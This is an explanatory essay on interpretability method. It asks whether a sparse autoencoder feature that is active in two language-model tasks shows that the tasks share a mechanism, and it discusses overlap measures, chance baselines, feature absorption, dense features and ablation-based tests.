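# Co-activation and shared causal role when one feature appears in several tasks

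## The inference and the terms it needs

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to split a language model's internal activity into many simpler pieces, called features. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does from the computation inside it. On any one word of a text, most features are at zero and a few are above zero. Sometimes the same feature is above zero while the model does two different tasks, but this alone does not show that the model does both tasks in the same way.

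Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, use a set of tasks that includes copying and translation. In the copying task, the prompt is a string of random words in which "attorney impair georgia all berry" comes just before "enlarged". When the same five words appear again later, the correct continuation is "enlarged". In the translation task, the prompt lists some English words with their German equivalents and ends by asking for the German for "apple", so the correct continuation is "Apfel".

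Suppose an analyst finds the same feature active at the last position of both prompts, where the model is about to answer. Both tasks seem to require retrieving something from earlier in the prompt. She concludes that the model has a single retrieval mechanism, that the feature is part of it, and that both tasks use it.

She might be right, but so far she has seen only that the same feature is active on prompts from two tasks. This is called co-activation, though the word can also mean that two different features are active together. Reaching her conclusion from this observation takes several more steps, and describing them requires some terms.

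### The residual stream and the logits

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At layer $\ell$ it is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added up to that point:

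$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention heads, which move information between token positions, and $m_k$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The stream does no processing itself. Researchers say that layers "read" from it and "write" to it, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A component in an early layer can therefore directly affect one in a much later layer.

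After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, one score for each possible next token, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The model gets the copying prompt right if "enlarged" has the highest logit. When an experimenter changes something inside the model, the downstream effect is the resulting change in later layers or in the logits.

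### The sparse autoencoder

The individual numbers in $h$ are hard to interpret. Neurons have a similar problem: a single neuron often responds to several things that seem to have nothing to do with each other. A sparse autoencoder looks for better units. It has an encoder, which turns $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

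The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in some designs small positive values too. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the direction that this feature adds to the reconstruction. The list $z$ is the sparse code, and it can be much longer than the original vector. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses 64 times as many features as the original vector has entries.

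In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

averaged over a large body of text. The first term rewards an accurate copy of $h$. The second rewards getting there with few and small activations, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Other designs simply keep the $k$ largest activations and discard the rest.

The copy $\hat{h}$ is never perfect, and the difference $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$ is called the reconstruction error. For the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained on a small research model, this error was between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in the activity. Replacing $h$ with $\hat{h}$ in a running model therefore alters the model before the experimenter changes any feature.

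The equations also show why the analyst's reasoning is attractive. When feature $j$ is active, it adds $z_j d_j$ to the reconstruction, and $d_j$ does not depend on the prompt. The feature therefore adds the same direction in copying and in translation, and only the amount can differ, so in that sense the "same thing" is happening in both tasks.

A feature in this sense is defined relative to one autoencoder, though. It may not be one of the model's own units, and a second autoencoder trained on the same activity may divide that activity differently. One reason is that, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out, no method based only on reconstructing the data can reliably distinguish two underlying features that always occur together in the training data. A single learned feature could therefore stand for two things that occur separately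 in the prompts an analyst later tests.

### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, and the connections between them, that causes a behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws a circuit as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, MLPs or features, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first node's output goes into the second.

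Their standard example fits the copying task. In a small model with two layers of attention, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. A head in the second layer uses that information to find the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and raises that token's logit. The second head depends on what the first has written, so a description of the circuit has to include the connection between them as well as the two heads. Likewise, a claim that two tasks share a circuit has to cover the connections between the parts as well as the parts found in both.

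Experimenters test claims about parts by changing them in the middle of a run, mostly in one of three ways.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to a reference value such as its average. The experimenter then lets the rest of the run continue and checks whether the answer gets worse.

Patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. In an example from Marks and colleagues, the first run has the input "The teacher" and the second has "The teachers", and the experiment measures how far the patch moves the model from "is" towards "are".

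In steering, the experimenter sets a feature's activation, or adds to it, at a chosen strength. In the common form that *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes, the experimenter adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the stream, positive to amplify the feature or negative to suppress it.

### Label and causal role

Most features come with a label, a short description of what activates them. Researchers usually get it by collecting the passages where the activation is highest and asking a person or another language model what they have in common. A feature's causal role is the rule by which its activation, together with its context, changes later computation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, note that a good label predicts when a feature will be active on new text but doesn't confirm its causal role.

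A feature's activation and its causal role are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use one word for both. Marks and colleagues, for instance, label a feature by what it activates on or by what it causes, so readers have to check which kind of label they are reading. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish the two with separate scores. They first multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that produces the logits, then list the tokens whose logits the direction raises most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score, unlike the input score, requires an intervention. They turn the feature up sharply on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and measure how much more likely the model becomes to produce a token from the list.

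The feature's role depends on more than the fixed direction $d_j$, because how an addition affects later layers depends on what else is in the stream. Imagine a later unit that adds up everything lying along one direction, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The feature contributes 0.8 along that direction in both tasks. On the copying prompt, other parts of the model have already contributed 0.7, so the unit outputs 0.5, and without the feature it would output zero. On the translation prompt, the other parts have contributed nothing, so the unit outputs zero with or without the feature. Real transformers contain many such units, and attention and normalisation also make the feature's effect depend on context.

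Conversely, a feature can keep the same role while its effects look different. Hoang and colleagues borrow the distinction between a value and a pointer from programming. A feature tied to Paris would carry much the same information into any prompt about Paris. A feature that supports copying would follow one rule throughout but work on whatever word the prompt supplies, so it might raise "enlarged" on one prompt and some unrelated word on the next.

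### The four premises

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate three questions that are often confused in this field: whether a model uses the information we can find in it, what role a part has once we know that it matters, and how the roles fit together into an organised computation. For one feature and two tasks, A and B, their distinctions suggest an argument with four premises.

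1. The feature is active on prompts of task A and on prompts of task B.
2. The feature is causally relevant to each task: changing it changes the model's performance or answer on A, and changing it does so on B.
3. The feature has the same effect in A as in B, under a stated standard of sameness.
4. The two tasks also share the parts that feed the feature and the parts that read it.

The conclusion is that tasks A and B share a mechanism. This means that, over a stated stretch of the computation, both tasks are solved by the same parts, doing the same work and connected in the same way.

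Co-activation supplies only premise 1. Joshi and colleagues explain the general point with the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The ladder's lowest rung is association (does A go with B?), and the next is intervention (does changing A change B?). Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the rung above. Co-activation is evidence on the lowest rung, however often it occurs and however an analyst measures the overlap, so it cannot establish the other three premises, which are all claims about what depends on what.

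The test for premise 2 is to ablate the feature on each task separately and compare the effect with that of ablating comparable features. In the opening example, the feature may respond only to a repetitive layout, which both prompts have. It would then be active on both, and its label would be accurate, but the later layers might not use it in one or both tasks.

Testing premise 3 requires comparing the feature's effects in the two tasks. The experimenter can make the same change in both tasks and check whether the same downstream effect follows, patch the feature's activation from one task into the other, or steer the feature across a range of strengths. These tests all depend on what counts as the same effect. The correct answers in the example are "enlarged" and "Apfel", so the feature cannot be helping both tasks by making one answer token more likely. It could be suppressing the same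 wrong tokens in both, or performing one operation on different words. An analyst who claims the effect is the same has to say which of these she means, because they are tested with different measurements.

For premise 4, the experimenter has to trace the circuit around the feature in each task and compare the two circuits, including their connections. The main tool is path patching, which alters the signal along one connection and leaves the others unchanged. People forget this premise most easily, I suspect because the first three already seem to describe a shared mechanism.

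Yet all three can be true while the conclusion fails. The model might find "enlarged" by matching the repeated words and find "Apfel" from vocabulary it learned in training, and both computations might end in a feature that marks the point where an answer word is due. Ablating that feature would hurt both tasks in the same way. The tasks would then share only a readout, the last steps that turn an internal result into an answer token. The conclusion refers to a "stated stretch of the computation" to cover such cases, where the analyst could still claim a shared readout but not a shared look-back-and-fetch mechanism.

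The absence of a feature active in both tasks also does not show that the tasks have separate mechanisms. Barez and colleagues describe a common fault of sparse autoencoders called feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its direction. An autoencoder might therefore represent a single copying operation with one feature for random words and another for translation lists.

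### Why people want the conclusion

The inference is appealing partly because it would save work. Tracing a circuit takes a lot of computing and researcher time, and Barez and colleagues list poor scaling to large models and complex behaviours among the main limits of the approach. Copying random words is easy to study, since an experimenter can generate as many prompts as needed and always knows the right answer. If translation ran on the same mechanism, researchers would already have much of the explanation for it. Some researchers make claims of this form. *Talking Heads*, a paper on how the layers of a transformer communicate, starts from a mechanism that inhibits items in the context in one task and argues that it underlies many other behaviours that retrieve something from context.

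Another motive is control. Marks and colleagues propose a method for editing a classifier that has learned to use the wrong cue, such as gender when it should identify a person's profession. A person inspects the features in the classifier's circuit and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task. The edit would be far more useful if it carried over to other tasks in which the same features are active. This requires premises 2 and 3, that the features matter in those tasks and have the same effect there. Premise 4 matters less to an editor, who may not care what feeds a feature so long as removing it has the same effect everywhere. But the same sharing would make the edit harder to contain, because a change meant for one task would also alter the others, even if that was unwanted.

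Even a monitor, which only reads a feature's activation and raises an alarm when the feature becomes active, raises the same problem. Premise 1 is enough for the alarm to go off in a second task, but the person on duty needs more than that to know what the alarm means there. If she learned on task A that the feature precedes a certain kind of error, she needs a reason to think it plays the same role in task B, and its being active in both tasks is not a sufficient reason.

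## What co-activation shows

Whether the feature is active in both tasks (Premise 1) depends on several choices the analyst makes when deciding which features belong to a task. A task is a set of prompts, each with many tokens, and a feature is usually active on only some of those tokens.

### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually collect the set of features active in each task and compute the intersection over union (IoU), or Jaccard index. This is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

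$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The IoU is 0 when the sets have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. It drops quickly as the overlap shrinks. For example, two sets of 100 features that share 50 have an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33.

The analyst has to decide how strongly a feature must fire to count as active. The simplest rule is to count any activation above zero. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses this rule to compare the features active on the same sentence in English, Russian and Serbian. It works fairly well there because the autoencoders have a learned threshold for each feature and output zero below it. At one middle layer of Google's Gemma-3-27B, the median active feature fired at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6 percent of active features were within 10 percent of it. An autoencoder without such thresholds also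 outputs very weak activations, so the IoU depends partly on the cutoff the analyst chooses.

Measuring co-activation also requires choosing which tokens to use. Karne compared using only the last token, averaging over all tokens, and taking each feature's maximum over all tokens. With the maximum, a feature counts if it fires anywhere in the text, and the IoU was near 1. The average behaved erratically from layer to layer. Only the last token cleanly separated related texts from unrelated ones. For the copying task, though, using only the last token leaves out part of the computation, because one of the two attention heads operates at earlier positions.

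Whether two tasks share a feature also depends on the fraction of prompts on which it must fire. Suppose a feature is active on 60 percent of copying prompts and 95 percent of translation prompts. The tasks share it under a 50 percent rule but not under a 90 percent rule. Strict rules leave few features. Hoang and colleagues required a feature to be active at the last token on at least 90 percent of a task's examples, and found between 4 and 78 features for each of their four in-context tasks, only a few of which recurred across tasks. The loosest rule counts any feature that fires on at least one prompt, so the sets keep growing as the analyst adds prompts.

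Even with all these choices fixed, the IoU depends on the autoencoder. When Karne replaced autoencoders of 16,384 features with ones sixteen times as wide, every IoU fell, though the ranking of the comparisons stayed the same. An IoU of 0.3 from one autoencoder and 0.2 from another may therefore describe the same amount of sharing.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose an autoencoder has 65,536 features, and 100 of them are active in each of two tasks. If each set of 100 were chosen at random from the whole dictionary, the two sets would share about 0.15 features on average (100 × 100 / 65,536). Finding 13 shared features, about 85 times that figure, would look like strong evidence that the tasks have something in common.

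Now suppose that 80 of each task's 100 features come from a pool of 500 that fire on most kinds of text. Even with random draws from the pool, the expected overlap is 80 × 80 / 500, or 12.8, and the other 20 features add almost nothing, so the IoU is about 0.07. The analyst would find her 13 shared features even if the tasks shared no computation.

The calculation generalises. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active in a task for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. If this probability is the same in both tasks and the tasks are independent, the expected number of shared features is

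$$\sum_i p_i^2 = \frac{K^2}{N} + N\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where $N$ is the size of the dictionary, $K$ is the expected number of active features per task, and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the probabilities across features. The first term is the 0.15 from above. The second is never negative, so a baseline that treats all features as equally likely gives the lowest possible estimate of chance overlap. In the example, nearly all of the 12.8 comes from the second term.

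Requiring that a feature recur in more tasks does not help much either. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several models, gives a formula for the overlap between sets of text positions. If $M$ sets of size $K$ are drawn independently from $N$ positions, they have an expected $K(K/N)^{M-1}$ members in common. For three tasks in the invented example, the formula predicts 0.0002 shared features under uniform drawing, but two if each task's 80 features are drawn from the pool of 500.

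Measurements on real text look more like the pool than like uniform drawing. The texts in Karne's study averaged 22.4 active features out of 16,384 at the middle layer mentioned above. Under uniform drawing, two such texts would share an average of 0.03 features, an IoU of 0.0007. But the IoU between an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one averaged 0.13 across the layers, or about five shared features for sets of this size. Sentences with the same meaning in the two languages averaged 0.39. That is a respectable threefold increase over unrelated sentences, but using uniform drawing as the baseline would have exaggerated it to more than five hundredfold.

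Some studies report a random baseline that is too easy to beat. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) compares the 32 most active features that different language models produce on the same text. It finds an IoU of about 0.6 and gives the random overlap as about 0.001, which is so low that it probably assumes features are drawn uniformly. An overlap of 0.6 may well exceed a stricter baseline too, but the comparison with 0.001 can't establish that.

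Wu and Zhu (2026) report an extreme case in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*. They trained an autoencoder on the vector messages that one model sends to another, and compared the features active in nine tasks. The average IoU was 0.906, and the highest, 0.922, was between a set of school mathematics problems and a set of programming problems. However, only 50 of the 4,096 features ever fired, and Wu and Zhu counted a feature as active in a task if any of the task's messages activated it. If each task used 47 or 48 of those 50 features, chosen at random, the IoU would be around 0.9. They recognise this problem and ask for comparisons that match set sizes and account for firing frequency.

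An analyst can build such a baseline in two ways. One is to replace each active feature with a random one that fires about as often on ordinary text, then measure how much the resulting sets overlap. The other is to use different prompts, as Karne did by pairing each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length. For copying and translation, a good comparison would be a third task with the same repetitive layout but nothing to retrieve. If copying overlaps as much with that task as with translation, the layout is the more likely explanation for the overlap.

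### Overlap and the length of the text

Prompt length affects overlap too. In *Circuits Updates*, a monthly set of informal notes from the AI company Anthropic, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) revisited earlier work on how a model represents the same text in different languages. They noticed that the IoU between a text and its translation rises as the text gets longer.

They considered two explanations for the extra overlap. The first was that it is spurious. Features may fire weakly because the model is uncertain or the autoencoder is imperfect, or they may track something unrelated to meaning, such as position in the text. The second was that the model builds a fuller representation of the content as it processes the text, one that is similar in both languages.

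To test whether the overlap was spurious, researchers compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, then the last sentences. Last sentences are not longer on average than first sentences, so if the overlap were spurious, the IoU should have been about the same for both. It was usually higher for the last sentences. When they repeated the test on unrelated paragraphs, the overlap was lower for the last sentences than for the first, as one would expect if the model's representation becomes more specific to the content over the course of a paragraph.

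The unrelated paragraphs are the more useful half of this test because if general-purpose features simply became more common later in a text, the overlap between unrelated last sentences would have risen too. Both results support the view that a fuller representation causes the upward trend, although spurious activity could still account for part of the overlap at any given length. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like preliminary results that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

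The chance level of overlap between two tasks changes with position, so a baseline taken from short prompts is wrong for long ones. A richer shared representation of the content also doesn't show that the model uses it in the same way for both tasks. For example, two tasks on the same long passage could overlap a great deal because both prompts are about a court case, while the model does quite different things with the information.

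### Features that are active almost everywhere

The pool of 500 features was invented, but real autoencoders contain something like it. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied "dense" features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. These features contribute heavily to chance overlap. A feature that fires on half of all tokens will be active on both of two unrelated tokens a quarter of the time, compared with once in 10,000 pairs for a feature that fires on one token in a hundred.

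Dense features seem to reflect something in the model itself, rather than an accident of autoencoder training that analysts could discard. Sun and colleagues took the activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, removed the directions belonging to the dense features, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new autoencoder still learned many dense ones.

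Some of these features track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Some, near the model's output, raise or lower the logits of many tokens that begin with the same letter. Others affect how spread out the model's predictions are. The authors could explain fewer than half. A feature that tracks distance from the start of the text may well be active on both the copying prompt and the translation prompt, but it would be just as active on a recipe of the same length. Its activity on both prompts therefore isn't evidence of anything that these two tasks share and others don't. It would still be a mistake to call the feature noise, because the model may use it in both tasks.

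One group of dense features raises a different problem because the features seem to stand for whatever the current topic is. They stay active over long stretches of text and come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. In one text, one member of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features were active on healthcare and on a press conference.

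Sun and colleagues tested these pairs by steering. They had the model continue a text with and without a push towards one member of the pair, and a second language model judged which member's examples the continuation resembled. For several pairs in the middle layers, steering reliably moved the continuation towards the topic that the feature had marked in that text. When the judge saw examples from other texts instead, it usually couldn't tell. For the best-performing pairs, the share of "unclear" verdicts rose from 2–5 percent to 53–80 percent. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each feature has one very general meaning that nobody has managed to describe. But if their reading is right, such a feature can be active in two tasks and carry different information in each, even though its direction stays the same.

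What a feature indicates can also change outside this group. *PULSE* (2026) uses features to score how helpful the worked examples in a prompt are, with separate weights for each of four datasets. The features that count in any two datasets overlap with an IoU of at most 0.112, ignoring sign. Of the features that count in exactly two datasets, 44.1 percent point towards a helpful example in one and an unhelpful example in the other. Of those that count in all four, 75 percent have mixed signs. If each sign were positive or negative with equal chance, these figures would be 50 and 87.5 percent, so a feature's sign in one dataset is only a modest guide to its sign in another.

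### When the overlap is missing

A low overlap can also mislead, since an autoencoder may represent one thing with different features in different contexts. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show two ways this happens. They asked Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word, a task they chose because the right answer is always known.

The milder problem is feature splitting, where an autoencoder learns several narrow features instead of one general one. One autoencoder had separate features for words that start with lowercase "l" and words that start with capital "L", with no single feature for both. If one task used lowercase words and another used capitalized words, their feature sets would not share a first-letter feature, even if the model handled the letter identically in both tasks.

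Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another autoencoder had a feature that fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's component along the "starts with S" direction was about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Ablating the "short" feature badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Ablating it had no significant effect once the "starts with S" component was removed from its direction, which shows that the model had been using the first-letter information carried by the "short" feature.

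This follows from the way autoencoders learn. In the training formula given earlier, each unit of activation adds $\lambda$ to the loss. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions at right angles, each of length 1, and the word needs both. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature of length 1 pointing halfway between them needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which adds only about $1.41\lambda$ and reconstructs the activity equally well. Because "short" always starts with S, the single feature works every time the word appears. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy setting with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, it absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

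Absorption appeared in all of the several hundred autoencoders tested on a language model, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes over.

Something similar may be happening across languages. Karne took features that fired on a sentence in both English and Russian and whose labels described its content, then checked whether they fired on other versions of the sentence. At a late layer, they failed to fire on 7.3 percent of English paraphrases and 30.1 percent of Serbian versions. The failure rate was 25.6 percent in Serbian's Latin script and 34.6 percent in its Cyrillic script, although the sentences differed only in script. A related feature may fire in the missing one's place, as Karne suggests, or the model may represent the rarer script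 less well, and a count of shared features can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What co-activation is good for

Co-activation is still useful. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) use it in the word's other sense, looking for different features that fire together within one prompt. They gave Gemma 2 2B questions that combine a concept with a relation, such as China and "capital city", and kept the most active features at each layer. They then linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. After discarding features that fire on more than 1 percent of ordinary text, they were left with separate groups of linked features.

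With only a handful of prompts, this step reduced thousands of features per layer to a short list of candidates. It also showed the kind of overlap that matters for premise 1. The main group of features for China was identical whether the question was about the capital or the currency, and the group for "language" was nearly the same for China and Nigeria.

The correlations could not show which groups mattered. Ablating the groups one at a time showed that typically two or three had a much larger effect on the output than the rest. The features' labels were a poor guide to which groups these were. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain. The interventions also showed what the groups did. Before ablation, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 percent as China's capital. Without the China group, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, so it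 had lost the country but still answered with capitals. Removing the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group made the model answer "Abuja".

They repeated such swaps for three kinds of question:

| What the authors swapped | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept (China to Nigeria) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation (capital to language) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
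| Both at once | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The last column is the most instructive because co-activation produced groups for verbs, as it had for countries, but every attempt to switch the model to giving a synonym, an antonym or a past tense failed. Ablating the verb groups also reduced accuracy on country questions to 73 percent and on translation to 64 percent, while ablating the country groups did not change accuracy on verbs. Nothing in the correlations had indicated which groups would work.

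The country results are good evidence that the same features do the same job in questions about capitals and currencies. But the results depend on how the authors selected and sometimes merged the groups by hand, using rules that varied with the task. They also leave out dense features, which the model evidently needs, since ablating them made its output incoherent. The links within each group are only correlations, because the authors intervened on features but not on the connections between them.

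## Whether the feature matters in both tasks: ablation

Deng and colleagues found that most groups of co-active features had little effect on the answer when removed. A feature that is active in both copying and translation may likewise matter to both tasks, to one or to neither. Premise 2 is that it matters to both, and the usual way to test this is ablation.

### One ablation, step by step

Suppose an experimenter wants to ablate feature $j$ on a copying prompt. She runs the model up to the layer that the autoencoder covers, passes the vector $h$ through the autoencoder, and keeps both the list of activations $z$ and the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. She then changes one entry of the list, from $z_j$ to a replacement value $z'_j$, decodes the altered list and adds the stored error back:

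$$h' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \neq j} z_i d_i + z'_j d_j + \varepsilon = h + (z'_j - z_j)\, d_j$$

The terms she didn't change cancel, so the procedure amounts to adding a multiple of the feature's direction to $h$. If the replacement value is zero, she subtracts $z_j d_j$. If she left out the error term, she would measure the autoencoder's inaccuracy along with the feature's effect.

She lets the remaining layers run on $h'$ and summarises the output in a number $m$. This could be accuracy, or it could be the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. The feature's indirect effect on the prompt $x$ is the change in that number:

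$$\text{IE}(m; j; x) = m\big(x \mid \text{do}(z_j = z'_j)\big) - m(x)$$

The "do" is Pearl's notation for a value that the experimenter sets. The name "indirect effect" comes from mediation analysis, where it means the part of an input's effect on the output that passes through one intermediate variable. If $m$ is the logit difference, a negative indirect effect means that the feature was helping. The experimenter averages the effect over many copying prompts, then separately over many translation prompts.

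She also has to choose which tokens to ablate the feature at. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ablate at every position except the first. Ablating only at the last token would miss a feature that affects the output through earlier tokens.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Testing every feature of a 65,536-feature autoencoder this way would take 65,536 extra runs per prompt. Marks and colleagues, whose method many later studies of autoencoder features follow, avoid this with an approximation called attribution patching. It multiplies the change in the activation by the slope of $m$ with respect to that activation:

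$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = (z'_j - z_j)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}$$

One backward pass through the model, the same calculation that training uses, gives the slopes for all features at once.

The estimate is exact if $m$ changes linearly with the activation, which it often doesn't. In the earlier example of a unit with a threshold, removing the feature's contribution of 0.8 on the copying prompt lowered the unit's output by only 0.5, because the output can't fall below zero. Attribution patching predicts a change of −0.8 instead, because the slope at the starting point is 1.

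The more accurate version, based on a technique called integrated gradients, averages the slope over $N$ points between the original activation and the replacement:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = (z'_j - z_j)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z_j + \frac{k}{N}(z'_j - z_j)}$$

In the example, the slope is 1 while the feature's contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and 0 after that. The average slope over the whole path is 0.625, and 0.625 × −0.8 gives the correct −0.5. Marks and colleagues use ten points along the path, which is slower but practical on a small model. They found that the simple version was accurate for most of the model but underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

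These estimates are best for shortlisting features that seem to matter in either task. The experimenter can then run the actual ablation on those features.

### Choosing the replacement value

Ablation most commonly sets the feature to zero. Hanna and Mueller (2024) defend this choice in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, arguing that a sparse feature is above zero only when it moves the activity away from its average, so zero is its normal state. This argument applies less well to the dense features described in the previous section, some of which are rarely at zero.

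Another choice is to replace the feature's activation with its mean. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, Marks and colleagues set everything outside it to its average value at that token position over the task's prompts. This removes only what differs between prompts. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 at the end of every copying prompt and makes later layers copy something. Its mean is also 5, so mean ablation changes nothing and the feature appears not to matter. This is a serious drawback here because searching for shared features by co-activation will tend to find features that are active on nearly every prompt of both tasks. Mean ablation also gives a feature a small activation wherever it was inactive.

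The experimenter can also resample, replacing the feature's value with its value on another randomly chosen prompt, so that each replacement is a value the feature does take. But the results vary from draw to draw, so she has to average over many draws, and the new value may bring in information from the other prompt.

With two tasks, the same ablation rule can produce two different interventions. If the feature averages 5 on copying and 1 on translation, replacing it with each task's own mean sets it to 5 in one and 1 in the other. Zero ablation sets it to 0 in both, although removing an activation of 5 is a bigger change than removing an activation of 1. I would report zero ablation together with one of the other two.

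### Four possible outcomes

For one feature and two tasks, the ablations can come out in four ways:

| Effect on copying | Effect on translation | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The feature is causally relevant to both tasks, so premise 2 holds. It may still do different work in each. |
| Yes | No | The model uses the feature for copying. Its activity in translation may be a by-product. |
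| No | Yes | The model uses the feature for translation. Its activity in copying may be a by-product. |
| No | No | Neither task seems to need the feature, unless other parts of the model make up for its loss. |

The two mixed outcomes need a direct comparison of the effects. Suppose ablation lowers accuracy by 6 points on copying and 3 points on translation, each with a standard error of 2. The difference between the drops is 3 points with a standard error of about 2.8, which is weak evidence that ablation affects the two tasks differently. The feature therefore shouldn't be put in the second row just because the drop on copying is statistically significant and the drop on translation is not.

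Equal drops in accuracy are just as easy to misread. If ablating the feature lowers accuracy from 90 to 70 percent on both tasks, the feature matters in both, but its effects may be quite different. On copying, ablation might lower the logit of "enlarged". On translation, it might leave the logit of "Apfel" unchanged and raise the logit of the English word "apple" above it.

Accuracy after ablation also depends on how close the model was to a mistake. Suppose ablation reduces the logit difference by 1 in both tasks. If the correct answer originally led by 3 on every copying prompt and by 0.5 on every translation prompt, accuracy stays at 100 percent for copying but falls to zero for translation. Conversely, a large effect on a task with wide margins and a small effect on a task with narrow margins can cause the same drop in accuracy. Logit differences avoid this problem, but they compare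 only two tokens, so they can't show that the feature does the same thing in both tasks.

### How well activation predicts the effect of an intervention

If activation data predicted the results of ablations, experimenters could skip most of the ablation work. Guo and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using one autoencoder at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms, adding numbers and working out who received an object. They chose features on 7,063 prompts and used 1,755 others to measure effects on the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations for that task. They compared only prompts with the same answer and the same length.

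For each feature, they fitted a straight line relating the model's activity along the feature's direction at the last token to the log-probability of the answer. If prompts with one more unit of the feature tend to have a log-probability 0.3 higher, the predicted effect of adding a unit is an increase of 0.3. This test is more generous than one based on co-activation, because the slope reflects how the feature varies with the model's success, while co-activation records only that the feature is on.

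For the features with the steepest slopes, the slope typically predicted an effect 130 to 400 times as large as that of a small push along the feature's direction, depending on the model. The gradient estimate matched the effects of those pushes almost exactly. For features chosen by a statistical method that allows for correlations between features, the gradient estimate was typically 3 to 5 percent of the slope. The slopes also predicted the effects of ablation less accurately than the gradient estimate did. Their average error on GPT-2 was 0.33 standard deviations, against 0.03 for the gradient estimate, and on the smaller Gemma model it was 0.22 against 0.10.

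The slope also often got the direction of the effect wrong. Among ablations that changed the output at all, the gradient gave the correct sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases and the slope in 17 to 35 percent. The slope scored below 50 percent partly because it predicts no change when a feature is inactive at the last token, and Guo and colleagues count that as a wrong sign. On three of the four models, about three in ten of the features chosen by the statistical method were inactive at the last token but still had a noticeable estimated effect. Any count of co-activation that used only the last token would miss these features.

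Counting only the cases where both the slope and the gradient estimate were clearly different from zero gives a fairer measure of real reversals. The signs disagreed in 27 of 141 such cases for features chosen by the statistical method, and in 22 of 80 for features chosen for their steep slopes. In about a fifth to a quarter of these cases, an analyst relying on the slope would therefore expect a harmful feature to help or a helpful one to harm.

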